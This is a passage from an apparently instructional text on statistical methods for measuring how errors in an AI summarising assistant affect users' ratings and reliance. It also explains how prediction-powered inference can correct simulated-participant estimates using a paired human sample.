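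### Comparing the ratings with the accuracy curve

Suppose the experiment produces these results:

| Group | Accuracy | Usefulness (1–7) | Change from clean (SDs) | Summaries relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 5.6 | – | 84% |
| Low noise, mild errors | 90% | 5.3 | −0.25 | 80% |
| Low noise, severe errors | 90% | 4.7 | −0.75 | 66% |
| High noise, mild errors | 75% | 5.0 | −0.50 | 74% |
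| High noise, severe errors | 75% | 4.1 | −1.25 | 52% |

Usefulness fell by 1.5 points in the last group, from 5.6 to 4.1, which is 1.25 times the clean group's standard deviation of 1.2. A percentage fall would depend on how the answers are numbered, because a rating scale has no true zero. The fall is 27 per cent with the seven answers numbered from 1 to 7, but it would be 33 per cent if the shop had numbered them from 0 to 6, giving averages of 4.6 and 3.1. The fall in points and in standard deviations would be the same on both scales.

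The testers can draw the accuracy curve and, on a separate graph below it, the change in usefulness at each noise level, with one line for mild errors and another for severe ones. Drawing them on one graph with two vertical axes would be misleading, because the choice of scales would determine where the lines crossed. The testers should also report the original averages, since the same 1.5 points would be more standard deviations in a group with more similar ratings.

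In these results, five mild errors in 20 summaries did less damage than two severe ones. To test whether the kind of failure predicts ratings once accuracy is in the model, the testers leave out the clean group and fit:

change in usefulness = γ₀ + γ₁ × (1 if accuracy is 75%) + γ₂ × (1 if errors are severe)

The estimates are about −0.38 for γ₁ and −0.63 for γ₂, with a margin of error of roughly 0.16. Severity therefore predicts usefulness even when accuracy is equal. If γ₂ had been close to zero with a small margin of error, the accuracy curve alone would have predicted how these errors affected usefulness.

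The testers should not add detection to this model. If severe errors lower ratings partly because people notice them more often, holding detection constant would remove part of the effect the testers want to measure. Instead, they can report hit rates alongside the result.

They should, however, repeat the test using accuracy as participants judged it. Suppose participants accept two of the five mild errors in the high-noise set as good summaries but none of the severe ones. They would then judge the assistant with mild errors to be right 85 per cent of the time, not 75. Some of the apparent effect of severity would come from semantic disagreement about what counts as an error.

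Reliance fell in every group that saw errors. This cost participants money when the errors were mild, because opening messages wasn't worth 3p, but it was sensible when the errors were severe. Participants in the last group may still have relied on the assistant too much. A quarter of the summaries they had seen were wrong, yet they acted on about half of the next ones without opening the message.

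### Adding simulated ratings

Suppose the shop later updates the assistant and wants to measure the loss of trust again with fewer people. It could use simulated participants, but they make known errors, so the shop can't simply replace people with them. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which even predictions that were right 90 per cent of the time produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30 per cent.

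*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the simulated average with a smaller sample of people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate for an average as:

estimate = average of many simulated ratings + average of (human − simulated) in the paired sample

The shop simulates 10,000 participants who use the new assistant, and their trust falls by an average of 0.6 points. It also recruits 200 people at random from the population that the simulations represent. For each person, it simulates a counterpart with the same profile and messages. The people's trust falls by an average of 1.15 points and their counterparts' by 0.65, so the correction is 0.5 points. The corrected estimate is a fall of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 points.

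The estimate from the 200 people alone would have been 1.15. The corrected estimate is slightly lower because the simulated loss was larger in the paired sample than among all 10,000, which suggests the 200 people had profiles or messages that led to slightly larger losses than average.

The correction removes the simulator's average bias, but it does not always make the estimate more precise. With *n* people and *N* simulations, the margin of error is:

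1.96 × √(variance of (human − simulated) / *n* + variance of simulated / *N*)

Suppose people's losses have a standard deviation of 1.5 and simulated losses have a standard deviation of 1.0. The margin of error from the 200 people alone is 0.21. Adding the simulations reduces it to 0.17 if human and simulated losses have a correlation of 0.6, but increases it slightly if the correlation is 0.3.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by estimating from the data how much weight to give the simulated ratings, from 0, which ignores them, to 1, which gives the formula above. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can still do worse than using people alone, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of the weight. For bell-shaped data and a very large number of simulations, the method does better than people alone only if the correlation between simulated and human ratings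 exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of people. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 people and 0.24 with 20, so the method is less dependable when the shop tries to get by with few participants.

The savings have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues report one study in which 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones as informative as at most 11,275, and another with gains of up to 14 per cent. A gain of 13 per cent would let the shop recruit about 155 people per group instead of 175. (The same method can reduce the work of rating severity. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to human annotation, but it estimates averages and would not reliably sort individual errors into mild and severe.)

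Prediction-powered inference fails if the paired people are not a random sample of the population that the simulations represent. If the shop pairs only young staff but simulates staff of all ages, the correction measures the simulator's error only for young staff. The shop also cannot use the same people's ratings both to tune the simulator and to calculate the correction, because the simulator would look more accurate than it is. A correction from the old assistant may also be wrong for the new one, whose errors may annoy people in ways the simulator doesn't predict.

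The paired sample is still needed when several simulators agree, because they may share the same error. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six language models with survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58 per cent of the variance in the models' errors was shared. Correcting the models with human answers from seven countries reduced their average error in the other five from 0.194 to 0.129, on a scale where 1 is the whole population.

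When researchers compare two groups, a simulation error cancels out only if it is the same in both. If simulated staff lose 0.5 points too little trust after both mild and severe AI errors, the difference between the groups will still be right. If they lose too little trust only after severe errors, the difference will be too small. The shop therefore needs real people in both groups and a separate correction for each.
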